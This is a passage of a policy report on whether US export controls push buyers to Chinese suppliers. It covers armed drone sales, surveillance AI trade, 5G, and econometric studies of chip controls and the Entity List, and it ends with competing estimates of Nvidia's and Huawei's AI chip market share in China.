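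The Chinese drones were usable weapons. They are cheap and stay airborne for a long time, but tend to be slower and carry less than American models, according to *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Iraq reportedly carried out at least 260 strikes on Islamic State with its CH-4Bs between October 2015 and February 2018. By the end of June 2019, however, only one of more than ten was fully fit for missions, according to an American government report described in The War Zone's *Only One Of Iraq's Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable*. Poor Chinese quality may be only part of the explanation, since Iraq's American-made ScanEagle drones had flown just two sorties since March because of a lapsed maintenance contract and signal interference.

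Jordan's sale of its Chinese CH-4B drones also needs careful interpretation. In November 2018 a senior officer said the air force was unhappy with them, and in June 2019 it put them up for sale. But UAS Vision's *Jordan Sells Off Chinese UAVs* gives the official explanation as a restructuring to simplify the fleet, and the sale notice also offered 23 other aircraft, including American helicopters and a Lockheed transport. The officer's complaint is better evidence of a quality problem than the sale is, though he gave no reasons.

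In the UAE, the main handicap of Chinese drones was that they were hard to connect to other equipment. The United States does not let its partners link them to Western command systems because it fears leaks. The Emirati air force therefore flew its Chinese Wing Loongs mostly on self-contained strike missions. It kept its unarmed Predators, which had better sensors and worked with its American systems, for sensitive reconnaissance. AIN (2023), an aviation news service, calls the Chinese aircraft "less than satisfactory" for this reason.

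RUSI's interviews suggest that the UAE and Jordan also bought Chinese drones partly to persuade Washington to sell them armed Predators or the larger Reapers. This may have worked. In RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China 'sells the hell out of' armed drones* (2019), Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the institute, linked the Trump administration's looser approach partly to the Emirati purchases. Purchases made to gain leverage overstate how far the buyer has switched to Chinese suppliers.

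#### Turkey overtakes China

The most detailed public record of the trade is the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, counting sales, leases and gifts. From 2018 onwards, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. Combining these shares with the totals since 1995 in JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*, which come from the same dataset, gives a rough split by period.

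| Supplier of armed drones | Before 2018 | 2018 to September 2023 | Total since 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| China | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| United States | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The table counts each deal once, whatever its size, so it is a poor guide to the number of aircraft, but it does show how quickly the leading substitute changed. China's total drone sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey was the world's largest supplier. The six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 all bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. *UAE displays new UAVs*, by Binnie for the defence publisher Janes, describes photographs that suggest the UAE itself was flying TB2s by 2023.

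The American rules opened the market first to China and then, on a larger scale, to Turkey, a NATO ally with its own foreign policy. CSIS argues that the rules spurred the Turkish drone industry and left Ukraine with Turkish drones instead of American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. CNAS agrees that the MTCR led to competition from China and Turkey, but also attributes Turkey's success to short delivery times and the TB2's reputation from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Some of these buyers would probably have preferred a cheap, proven drone to an expensive American one even without the restrictions.

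#### Loosening the rule

The United States has eased its drone export policy several times. The first Trump administration announced a more permissive policy in April 2018. In July 2020 it began treating selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial for aircraft such as the Reaper. The Biden administration kept that change, and in January 2025 it gave officials more discretion over Category I sales to certain partners. On 15 September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports.

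American sales barely rose in the years soon after the 2020 reinterpretation of the missile rules, which suggests that the rules had not been the main obstacle. CNAS found that the United States still "rarely exported" armed drones after the change. CSIS attributes the weak effect to the State Department's nonproliferation offices, whose guidance for the new process added delays and conditions. There were also unrelated obstacles. The UAE's order for the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, was held up for years by a dispute over F-35 fighters, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* notes that as of September 2025 Washington was still not supplying large drones to Ukraine, for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

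Larger deals began in 2025, some of them before the September change. On 26 March the State Department approved a possible $1.96 billion sale of MQ-9Bs to Qatar, according to the DSCA (2025), the Pentagon's agency for foreign arms sales. By May the manufacturer, General Atomics, was discussing a package of up to 200 aircraft with Saudi Arabia, it told Breaking Defense. In September Reuters (2025) reported that the new policy would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to the kingdom. By July 2026 the company had signed $12 billion of MQ-9B deals worldwide, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. That total does not separate orders from before and after the rule change.

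The South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market* reports that Saudi Arabia was the second-largest customer for Chinese drones up to 2018 and that China had offered to help it build its own. Saudi Arabia still wants the American aircraft, and if the sale goes through, it would suggest that buyers lost to China can return to US suppliers.

AI-enabled weapons have begun to enter the same negotiations. The Saudi talks cover up to 200 collaborative combat aircraft as well as up to 130 MQ-9Bs, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*. Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and depend far more on onboard software than a remotely piloted Reaper does. The sale was still under discussion, so it is evidence of demand but not yet of an export. Buyers of simpler loitering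 munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, already have several suppliers. Israel is the leading supplier, Poland has sent large numbers to Ukraine, and Iran has supplied Russia and Hezbollah.

### Facial recognition without an American withdrawal

China also sells surveillance systems to governments that Washington might not want to have them, but the critics' explanation doesn't work here. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 cross-border deals in facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. The data come from the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, each checked by research assistants, and from the websites and press coverage of every surveillance AI company the researchers could identify.

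A country that exports a lot of everything will also export a lot of surveillance AI. To account for this, the economists looked at whether each pair of countries traded at all in surveillance AI and in 16 other categories of advanced goods. After controlling for the size of both economies and the distance between them, they found that China's advantage over other exporters in the likelihood of trading was about 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other goods.

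They also found that, relative to its other advanced exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 2 to 42 points, but none of China's other advanced exports showed the same bias toward autocracies and weak democracies. The estimate for American exports was close to zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest, and the economists found no sign that these purchases were already rising before the unrest.

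Beraja and colleagues trace much of China's advantage to its home market. Chinese police forces buy facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and companies that win those contracts gain access to government data, such as street-camera footage, for training their models. In earlier work, they found that these companies became more likely to export. This is Krugman's argument about a protected home market, except that the advantage came from the Chinese state's own demand and no foreign supplier had to leave.

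American companies were selling throughout. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the sample made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. Some American firms may have avoided such customers or not announced deals with them. The dataset relies largely on company announcements and doesn't include sales that firms turned down. The researchers tested for underreporting by dropping the United States from the comparison between China and the rest of the world, and the results hardly changed. They know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals, so the counts are a poor measure of how much equipment was sold.

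These findings have two implications for AI controls. If Washington barred a repressive government from buying American AI and China then supplied it, some of those sales would have happened anyway, so counting them all as backfill would overstate how much business the rule sent to China. But because China already has an established lead, such a ban would probably deny the buyer very little. The dataset includes Huawei's 2015 "safe city" project in Laos. Huawei's 2026 bid in Egypt, which includes surveillance uses, extends the same business.

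### 5G and solar cells

Huang warns against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G" in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. The comparison shows his fear about standards and influence, but export controls were not the reason the United States lost its place in 5G.

An American company leads the market for AI chips, but no large American company made complete mobile networks by the time 5G arrived. Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia of Finland later bought the combined company. Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia's joint venture with Siemens in 2011. Huawei had grown through a large home market, low prices and state-backed credit for its customers, and was already the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment when Washington cut off chip sales to its smaller Chinese rival ZTE in April 2018. Countries that refused Huawei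 mostly turned to Nokia and Ericsson of Sweden.

American controls later hurt Huawei's position abroad. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027, after its security advisers concluded that new American limits on the company's chip supply had made the company's products riskier. Controls on a rival's inputs can therefore make third countries less willing to buy from that rival, the opposite of what the backfill argument predicts.

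The ZTE episode gives critics some support. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of the industry that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, describes it as a turning point for China's leaders, who used it to justify a harder push for self-reliance. The next year Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese chipmaker, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to the company at the time, so it was acting out of fear of a future rule. CSIS warns that a stronger desire for independence does not prove faster progress, which also takes skill, equipment and time. Beijing had already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as early as 2006 and set targets for replacing foreign chip equipment in 2015.

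CSIS then compares chipmaking equipment with equipment for making solar cells, on which the United States placed no export controls. China now dominates production of both solar cells and the equipment to make them. The solar machines are similar to those that process silicon wafers for chips, though simpler, and the Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic maker of both kinds. China has given the two industries similar subsidies but remains far behind in chipmaking equipment, which is under export controls. CSIS attributes most of the difference to chipmaking equipment being harder to make.

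Electric cars followed a similar course without controls. After Tesla began its push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018, it worked closely with local suppliers. A Chinese state newspaper reported in 2024 that Tesla's Shanghai factory bought more than 95 per cent of its parts in China. Many of those suppliers now serve Tesla's competitors, and former Tesla employees work for them. Selling and manufacturing freely in China can therefore also help build a rival. But nobody knows whether controls would have prevented China's rise in either industry, and CSIS does not claim that they would have.

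### What one case can prove about AI

Lost market share can return, as it did in satellites, and Chinese suppliers can win markets that Washington has not left, as they did in solar cells. The drone case shows that refused buyers will switch within a few years when a usable substitute is on sale. But we can't estimate a replacement rate for AI chips from these cases, because chips differ from drones and satellites in ways that affect that rate.

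One difference between armed drones and AI chips is the number a buyer needs. The UAE could fill its gap with between ten and forty aircraft, which China could build without straining its industry. A leading AI laboratory needs thousands of chips, and making them depends on restricted equipment, whereas Turkey could build a drone industry in about a decade and sell its products worldwide.

The cases are also mainly evidence on one of the two questions in the debate, how third countries react when American suppliers become difficult to deal with. The governments that Washington refused drones were mostly partners, and the customers for American satellites were spread around the world. The cases provide almost no evidence on whether a control can slow down a rival such as China, which is the main purpose of the chip rules. The satellite rule also had that purpose, but nobody has measured whether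 it worked.

Even for third countries, the evidence is an imperfect guide to AI. The Emirati air force could keep two kinds of drone for different jobs, but a company that trains models has strong reasons to settle on one kind of chip. AI customers could therefore be slower than drone customers to leave a supplier, and slower to return.

Refused sales that led to a Chinese order make news, and the manufacturers that lost the orders have every reason to publicise them, while there is little record of refused sales after which the buyer went without. Neither side chose its examples at random, so counting cases cannot show how often backfill happens or how much it replaces. Measuring that requires data on many companies, including some that a control affected and similar ones that it did not.

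## What statistical studies of firms and trade find

Six studies released between 2024 and early 2026 compare companies, or trade in particular goods, before and after an American export control on China. Those that track trade or supplier relationships all found that Chinese buyers lost American supply, but their findings differ on how much of it other sellers replaced. The studies of innovation reached opposite conclusions about whether the buyers became more or less inventive.

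Most of these studies' estimates come from difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much more one group changed than another. Suppose American firms sell Chinese buyers $100 million a year of a product before the government controls its export, and $90 million a year afterward. Over the same period, their annual sales of a similar, uncontrolled product in China rise from $100 million to $120 million. If sales of the controlled product would have grown just as fast, the control reduced them by $30 million a year, a quarter of what the firms would have sold, even though sales fell by only $10 million.

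The method's main assumption, called parallel trends, is that the two groups would have moved together without the control. Researchers usually check whether they moved together before it. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven. The method also goes wrong if the control affects both groups. Suppose that buyers who could not get the controlled product spent some of the money on the uncontrolled one, and that this explains half of its growth. Without the control, sales of the controlled product would then have reached $110 million, and the true loss is $20 million. This problem is hard to avoid in research on backfill, because researchers are studying whether business moves from one seller to another.

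### Sellers outside China

The most direct test of backfill comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tested whether other exporters sold China more of the goods that the United States had controlled. They used monthly records, from January 2017 to August 2024, of exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia in 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment. They studied four American rules, from 2020 to 2023, that applied to every buyer in China, and left out rules that named particular companies. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of uncontrolled chip-industry products to China, and with exports of the same controlled products to other countries. The second comparison removes changes that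 affected a product worldwide, such as the pandemic chip shortage.

American exports of controlled chips to China fell by about 22 per cent on this measure, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 39 per cent. The other six exporters together sold no more chips to China than the comparison would predict, which suggests that on average they did not fill the gap. But the estimate is consistent with anything from a 12 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. Taiwan alone supplied around 38 per cent of China's chip imports in 2024, so even a rise too small for the method to detect could make up for the lost American shipments.

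Singapore's chip exports to China rose 37 per cent while Taiwan's fell 26 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the difference to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a withheld Nvidia chip can appear in customs statistics as a lost Taiwanese export. Some of Taiwan's fall may therefore be a direct effect of the American control.

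The timing suggests that Chinese buyers stocked up. Foreign chip exports to China were about 16 per cent above the level expected from the comparison in the month a control took effect, and about 36 per cent below it ten months later. The later fall could mean that Chinese factories had replaced some of the foreign supply, or that American licensing had begun to apply to foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule. The study does not separate these explanations.

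Exports of chipmaking equipment changed much more. The six exporters' sales of controlled equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, about $11.5 billion a year above the average before the controls. EU exports rose 139 per cent, Singapore's 94 per cent and Japan's 65 per cent, while Taiwan's fell 38 per cent. American equipment exports did not fall, so these gains did not replace lost American sales. Relative to the comparison products, American exports rose by about 19 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

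One explanation is that Chinese chipmakers saw Washington tightening its rules and bought what they could before the Netherlands and Japan did the same, which both began to do in 2023. The timing fits this explanation, since the increase took about eight months to build up and was far larger after the November 2023 rule (74 per cent) than after the October 2022 rule (28 per cent). Buyers who could not get the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, reportedly ordered more of the older models still on sale.

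Another explanation is that Beijing's subsidies were paying for new factories anyway, and the control made American firms miss part of the boom. If they had kept pace with their foreign rivals, their equipment exports to China would have been about 40 per cent higher. Bonnet and colleagues cannot fully separate the two explanations, because their method cannot remove a rise in Chinese demand for the specific products Washington controlled. When they allowed for changes in demand across broader groups of products, the 66 per cent estimate fell to about 37 per cent, so a good part of the original figure may reflect Chinese demand rather than the control. Either way, market share moved to European and Japanese firms, and Chinese factories got more machines.

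By contrast, the six exporters' sales of controlled chips to Russia, which was subject to some of the same rules, fell by about 93 per cent. Little of that fall can be attributed to the American rules, because Western governments had imposed their own sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But the difference between Russia and China fits the theory in the second section, which predicts that sales fall more when other suppliers join a control.

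#### An earlier rule on military uses

An earlier control, the 2007 "China Military Catch-All Rule", gives less support to the backfill argument. It required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Many exporters could not tell which customers had military ties and avoided the risk altogether.

BIS's 2006 draft of the list covered 77 categories of goods, and BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 remaining categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 per cent, and their imports of those goods from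 all countries fell by 55 per cent, so sellers elsewhere had not made up the loss.

Two features of the design probably make backfill look weaker than it was. BIS chose which products to drop partly by whether buyers could get them from other countries, so the products that stayed on the list were likely harder to replace. The comparison firms had by definition imported none of the controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of those goods could only rise, while some of the affected firms would have stopped buying anyway. However, the controlled goods' share of all Chinese imports from the United States also fell after 2007, and that figure does not depend on how the economists grouped the firms.

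#### Foreign suppliers of blacklisted companies

Both of those studies concern controls on products. A study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York covers controls on specific companies, using the Commerce Department's lists of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The most important is the Entity List. An American firm needs a licence to sell almost anything to a Chinese company on that list, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

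*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that when a Chinese company joined one of these lists, the revenue of its existing suppliers in the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Canada rose by 14 to 17 per cent compared with similar firms that sold to other Chinese customers. For suppliers in all countries outside the United States, the rise was only 3 to 5 per cent and barely distinguishable from zero. The larger rise is consistent with backfill by allied firms, but the study measured each supplier's total revenue, not its sales to the listed company, so the figure could also include growth in sales to other customers.

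There is also evidence in the other direction. Bonnet and colleagues cite a finding by Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China dropped significantly after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019. Japanese firms had an opportunity to win Huawei's business, but American rules limited what they could sell to it.

### Chinese suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues also found that, after a listing, a Chinese company ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed roughly 50 to 60 per cent more new ones with Chinese suppliers than unlisted companies did. Its total number of suppliers hardly changed, but the American share fell by about a quarter and the Chinese share rose by about a third.

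This is the clearest statistical sign of domestic backfill, but the evidence is thin. It consists of 211 yearly observations of listed companies, compared with about 271,000 of unlisted ones. The relationships come from a commercial database that draws on company filings, websites and press reports, and both sides have good reason to stop advertising a relationship after a company is listed. Most importantly, the economists counted suppliers without knowing what they supplied. A company that replaces one American chip designer with one Chinese designer has the same number of suppliers but perhaps a much worse chip, so the count can't be used to calculate a replacement rate.

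Investors seem to expect Chinese suppliers to gain. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a Peking University draft marked "very preliminary", examines share prices from five days before a company was added to the Entity List to five days after. Its Chinese suppliers' shares did better than the market would predict, and its American suppliers' shares did worse. The Chinese suppliers' profits later rose as well, and other firms in their industries hired more people and spent more on research. The researchers conclude that the Chinese suppliers were selling what American firms used to provide. A Chinese supplier's profits could also rise because Beijing directed money to its industry at the same time.

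The 2007 rule had a similar effect further up the supply chain. Liu, Liu and colleagues identified 1,321 Chinese firms that sold the affected importers the kinds of goods Washington had controlled. Their patent applications related to the controlled technologies rose by 361 per cent compared with suppliers of the dropped goods. The percentage is large because the starting point was low. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, or about one extra application a year for every 14 firms. The economists inferred who supplied whom from tax invoices for 2014, the earliest available, so some firms may have become suppliers only because they had developed a substitute by then.

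### The American firms that lost the sales

Critics of controls argue that lost sales weaken American companies as well as strengthening Chinese ones. Crosignani and colleagues studied listings from 2010 to 2022 and estimate that an American supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent, relative to the market, in the 20 days after one of its Chinese customers was added to a US export-control list. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers in the sample lost about $130 billion in total. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by about 9 per cent and their employment by about 7 per cent, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall.

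American suppliers also went further than the law required, becoming 50 to 75 per cent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list. They may have feared that those customers would resell the goods or end up listed themselves. The suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to compensate. Chinese companies that Washington never targeted also have to find new suppliers, which widens the opening for other sellers.

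AI chipmakers may not suffer the same losses as these suppliers, most of which were making electronics or industrial machinery before the recent AI boom and could not easily sell the same goods elsewhere. A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill would lose much less, for the reasons given in the second section. The $130 billion figure also measures investors' expectations, and it includes the cost to shareholders but not the security benefit that the listings were meant to provide.

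The effect on American research is even less certain. Liu, Ruan and Zheng report that American suppliers' patents became less valuable and received fewer citations after their customers were listed. Economists at the World Bank found no significant overall change in patenting by American firms in the affected technologies, but they did find a decline among firms that had worked with Chinese inventors.

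### The companies on the list

Being put on the Entity List shrinks a company. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined the accounts of 149 listed Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. After listing, these companies had 58 per cent less revenue, 33 per cent fewer employees and 36 per cent fewer assets than unlisted firms in the same industries. The revenue gap grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth. The study found no significant effect on profits or on the solvency ratio, which indicates whether a firm can meet its debts.

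These large effects may overstate the damage to China. The study includes only firms that kept publishing accounts, about one in eight of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. A listed company can set up a new firm under another name and move its business there, which would look like a collapse in revenue. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot detect this. If customers moved to unlisted Chinese competitors, China as a whole lost far less than the listed firms did.

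The study could also underestimate the damage because its sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after they were listed, which excludes any that went bankrupt quickly. Its finding that listed firms stay solvent is therefore weak evidence of how many fail. The same requirement excludes every company listed in 2023 or 2024, when BIS added 491 Chinese entries.

### Why the findings on innovation conflict

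The strongest version of the backfill argument is that controls push Chinese firms to invent what they can no longer buy. Liu, Liu and colleagues find that after the 2007 rule, the affected importers' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Patents related to the controlled technologies rose by 65 per cent. Liu, Ruan and Zheng also find more research and patenting among companies on the Entity List, and among unlisted firms that had imported the same goods. Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers from 2024 and 2025 with similar conclusions about listed companies.

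The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse. It matched Chinese firms that joined the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. The listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent. When patents were weighted by how often later inventors cited them, the fall was 14 per cent, so the average patent also became about 5 per cent less influential.

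| Study | Controls | Effect on Chinese buyers | Effect on other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet and colleagues | Products, 2020–2023 | American chip exports to China down 22% | Foreign chip exports unchanged; foreign equipment exports up 66% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Products, 2007 | Controlled imports from all countries down 55%; patents up 41% | Chinese suppliers file more related patents |
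| Crosignani and colleagues | Company lists, 2010–2022 | 50–60% more new Chinese suppliers | Allied suppliers' revenue up 14–17% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality | Patents up slightly in fields that supply the affected ones |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, to about 2022 | Revenue down 58%, employees down 33% | Not studied |
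| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | More research and patents | Chinese suppliers' profits up; American suppliers' profits down |

Much of the conflict in the findings comes from the difference between controlling a product and listing a company. The 2007 rule cut off certain imports, and a firm could work on replacements while the rest of its business continued. A company on the Entity List loses access to nearly all American goods and often to American research partners too. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from firms that had previously shared patents with American inventors. Listed firms without such ties did not patent less, and by some measures they patented more. Liu, Liu and colleagues mention a comparable product control imposed by China. Alfaro and co-authors found that after Beijing cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010, foreign industries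 that depended on them innovated more and other suppliers appeared.

The studies also count different kinds of patents. The World Bank economists included only invention patents, which protect new technical solutions. The study of the 2007 rule also counted utility models, a cheaper form of protection for smaller improvements that patent offices examine less strictly. The rise it found was not all low-grade work, because the number of invention patents that the Chinese office later granted also increased. But the economists did not measure how the patents compared in quality with the technologies that the firms had lost. Citations are also an imperfect test of this. A listed company may file fewer patents abroad because it has lost its foreign customers, which would reduce its measured output even if its laboratories were as productive as before.

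Research intensity, another common measure, can mislead in the opposite direction. It usually means research spending divided by sales, so if a company's sales fall by 58 per cent and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity more than doubles.

The results also depend on which firms a study examines, and here the studies agree more. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in the fields whose technology the listed firms used, and fell in fields that built on the listed firms' work. The study of the 2007 rule also found that Chinese suppliers patented more in the controlled technologies. A control could therefore set back the company it targets while creating customers for the Chinese firms that hope to supply it. This is the mechanism behind Jensen Huang's warning about a protected home market, but more patents at a supplier do not show that its product can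 replace the American one.

The World Bank study covers a short period, since it looks at firms listed in 2019 or earlier and most of those listings were recent. The study of the 2007 rule has more than six years of results and found that the increase in patenting lasted. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, fell sharply and then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. They suggest that new patents may explain the recovery but could not check this. If firms need several years to reorganise their research, an early fall and a later rise could both be real.

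Subsidies are the most serious difficulty for every study that finds more innovation. China's national chip fund began its second phase, of about $28 billion, in 2019, the year Huawei joined the Entity List. Beijing had called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in 2006, a year before the military end-use rule. Electrical machinery, the customs group that includes chips, was one of the largest among the controlled products. If subsidies went to the controlled industries, or to listed firms in particular, their effects would look like a response to the American rule. Some of the subsidies may have been a response, given to companies because Washington had blacklisted them, and removing those from the estimate would remove part of the control's effect. None of the studies has the records to separate them from subsidies that China would have given anyway.

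The findings on innovation by affected importers also weaken under stricter tests. When Liu, Liu and colleagues matched each importer more closely with a similar firm, the rise in patenting remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. When they used a method that relies less on parallel trends but needs firms with complete records, most estimates stayed about the same size, but several were no longer statistically significant, possibly because the sample was much smaller.

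### AI chips, security and the years since 2024

None of the six studies isolates AI chips. The customs category for processors in the Joint Research Centre's data includes both AI chips and washing machine controllers, and accelerator cards and finished servers are often recorded under computer codes that the study leaves out. A 22 per cent fall in American exports of "chips" could therefore include a nearly complete stop in sales of the most powerful ones. Foreign makers could also have replaced half of the withheld AI chips without contradicting the finding that other countries did not sell more, because a change in the much larger trade in ordinary chips could have hidden the increase.

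The data also end in 2024, with the trade records stopping in August, before BIS began to license the H200 for China and well before the rule on rented computing. None of the studies covers the domestic chips that Chinese AI companies bought in 2025 and 2026.

These studies also do not measure security. Revenue, patents and supplier relationships are at best indirect signs of whether the Chinese military has better weapons or intelligence, or whether Chinese laboratories can train better models. A listed company could lose half its revenue and still deliver everything the army ordered. Controls could also slow a military programme without affecting any firm's published accounts.

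The restricted buyers in these studies are almost all Chinese. The trade data include some purchases by Russia and a few embargoed countries, but none by friendly governments or their companies after the United States refused to supply them. The results therefore help assess whether controls deny China capability, but they do not show whether a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil would turn to a Chinese supplier.

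## Who supplies AI chips inside China

Evidence on who has supplied China's AI companies since 2024 comes from market research, company accounts and licensing records. Chinese sellers, above all Huawei, have clearly taken much of Nvidia's business. But published figures for Nvidia's remaining share range from about a third of the market to nothing, mostly because they count different things.

### Nvidia's share: 95 per cent, 34 per cent or zero

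Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He has also said that its share then fell to zero. That is consistent with Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), which reported that Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China were "essentially nil" in the three months to October 2025.

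It does not fit the company's total sales. Customers headquartered in China spent $2.97 billion on Nvidia products in that quarter, and Reuters found that the figure had risen to $11.05 billion a year later. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) explains that it assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered, and that the chips may end up elsewhere. The China total therefore includes chips that a Chinese server maker buys and sells in finished machines in Europe, as well as gaming cards and PC chips.

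Only $2.4 billion of the $11.05 billion came from data-centre chips sold to China under American licences, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Gaming and PC products are unlikely to account for the other $8.65 billion, because Nvidia's worldwide sales of the product group that includes them were $7.2 billion in the previous quarter. Much of the $8.65 billion probably came from data-centre equipment that Chinese companies bought to use or resell abroad.

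Nvidia's earlier sales in China also look larger when counted by customers' headquarters. For the financial year to January 2025, this method gives $25.0 billion, compared with about $17 billion under an older method, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. The headquarters-based figure for the year before was $12.3 billion, so Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled after the first two rounds of chip controls, helped by weaker chips that it designed to stay within the rules. Its data-centre sales to them did not collapse until 2025.

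Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports market shares from the research firm IDC, based on the number of chips shipped rather than their value. Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 per cent of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* puts Nvidia's share for all of 2025 at 55 per cent, but warns against comparing a full year directly with half of one.

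Most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted cannot have been licensed data-centre chips. Nvidia's accounts show that licensed data-centre chips for China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the three months to July 2026, or under $890 million. Even at $20,000 each, which is probably an underestimate, that is fewer than 45,000 chips. The rest could have been weaker cards that need no licence, older stock or smuggled chips. IDC did not specify the products or whether its count included smuggled chips.

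The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of the market in 2025, which puts Nvidia's share 15 points below IDC's estimate. The two firms must be measuring different things. Bernstein forecast that in 2026 Nvidia's share would fall to about 8 per cent and Huawei's would reach about 50 per cent. A count limited to Nvidia's legal sales of advanced chips would be closer to that forecast than to IDC's half-year figure.

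| Figure | What it counts | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Market share, basis not stated | Before the controls | About 95% | – |
| Nvidia's accounts | Data-centre chips sold to China | August–October 2025 | Essentially nil | – |
| Nvidia's accounts | All sales to customers with headquarters in China | August–October 2026 | $11.05 billion | – |
| IDC | Data-centre AI chips shipped | 2025 | 55% | – |
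| IDC | Data-centre AI chips shipped | January–June 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein | Market share, basis not stated | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| Bernstein | Forecast | 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

Unit shares also don't reflect large differences in computing power between chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their total processing performance by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 2026 chips average about 0.59 H100-equivalents each, so those it shipped in the first half of the year add up to roughly 340,000. If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H20s, the weak model it designed for China, they would add up to at most 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 25 per cent of the two companies' combined computing power. If they were all smuggled B300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, they would add up to 2.3 million, or 87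 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but IDC's figures are consistent with both.

### Replacing the units

IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, a fall of 44 per cent. Other sellers' combined shipments rose by about 640,000, from about 690,000 to 1.33 million, which more than replaced Nvidia's lost shipments in number of chips.

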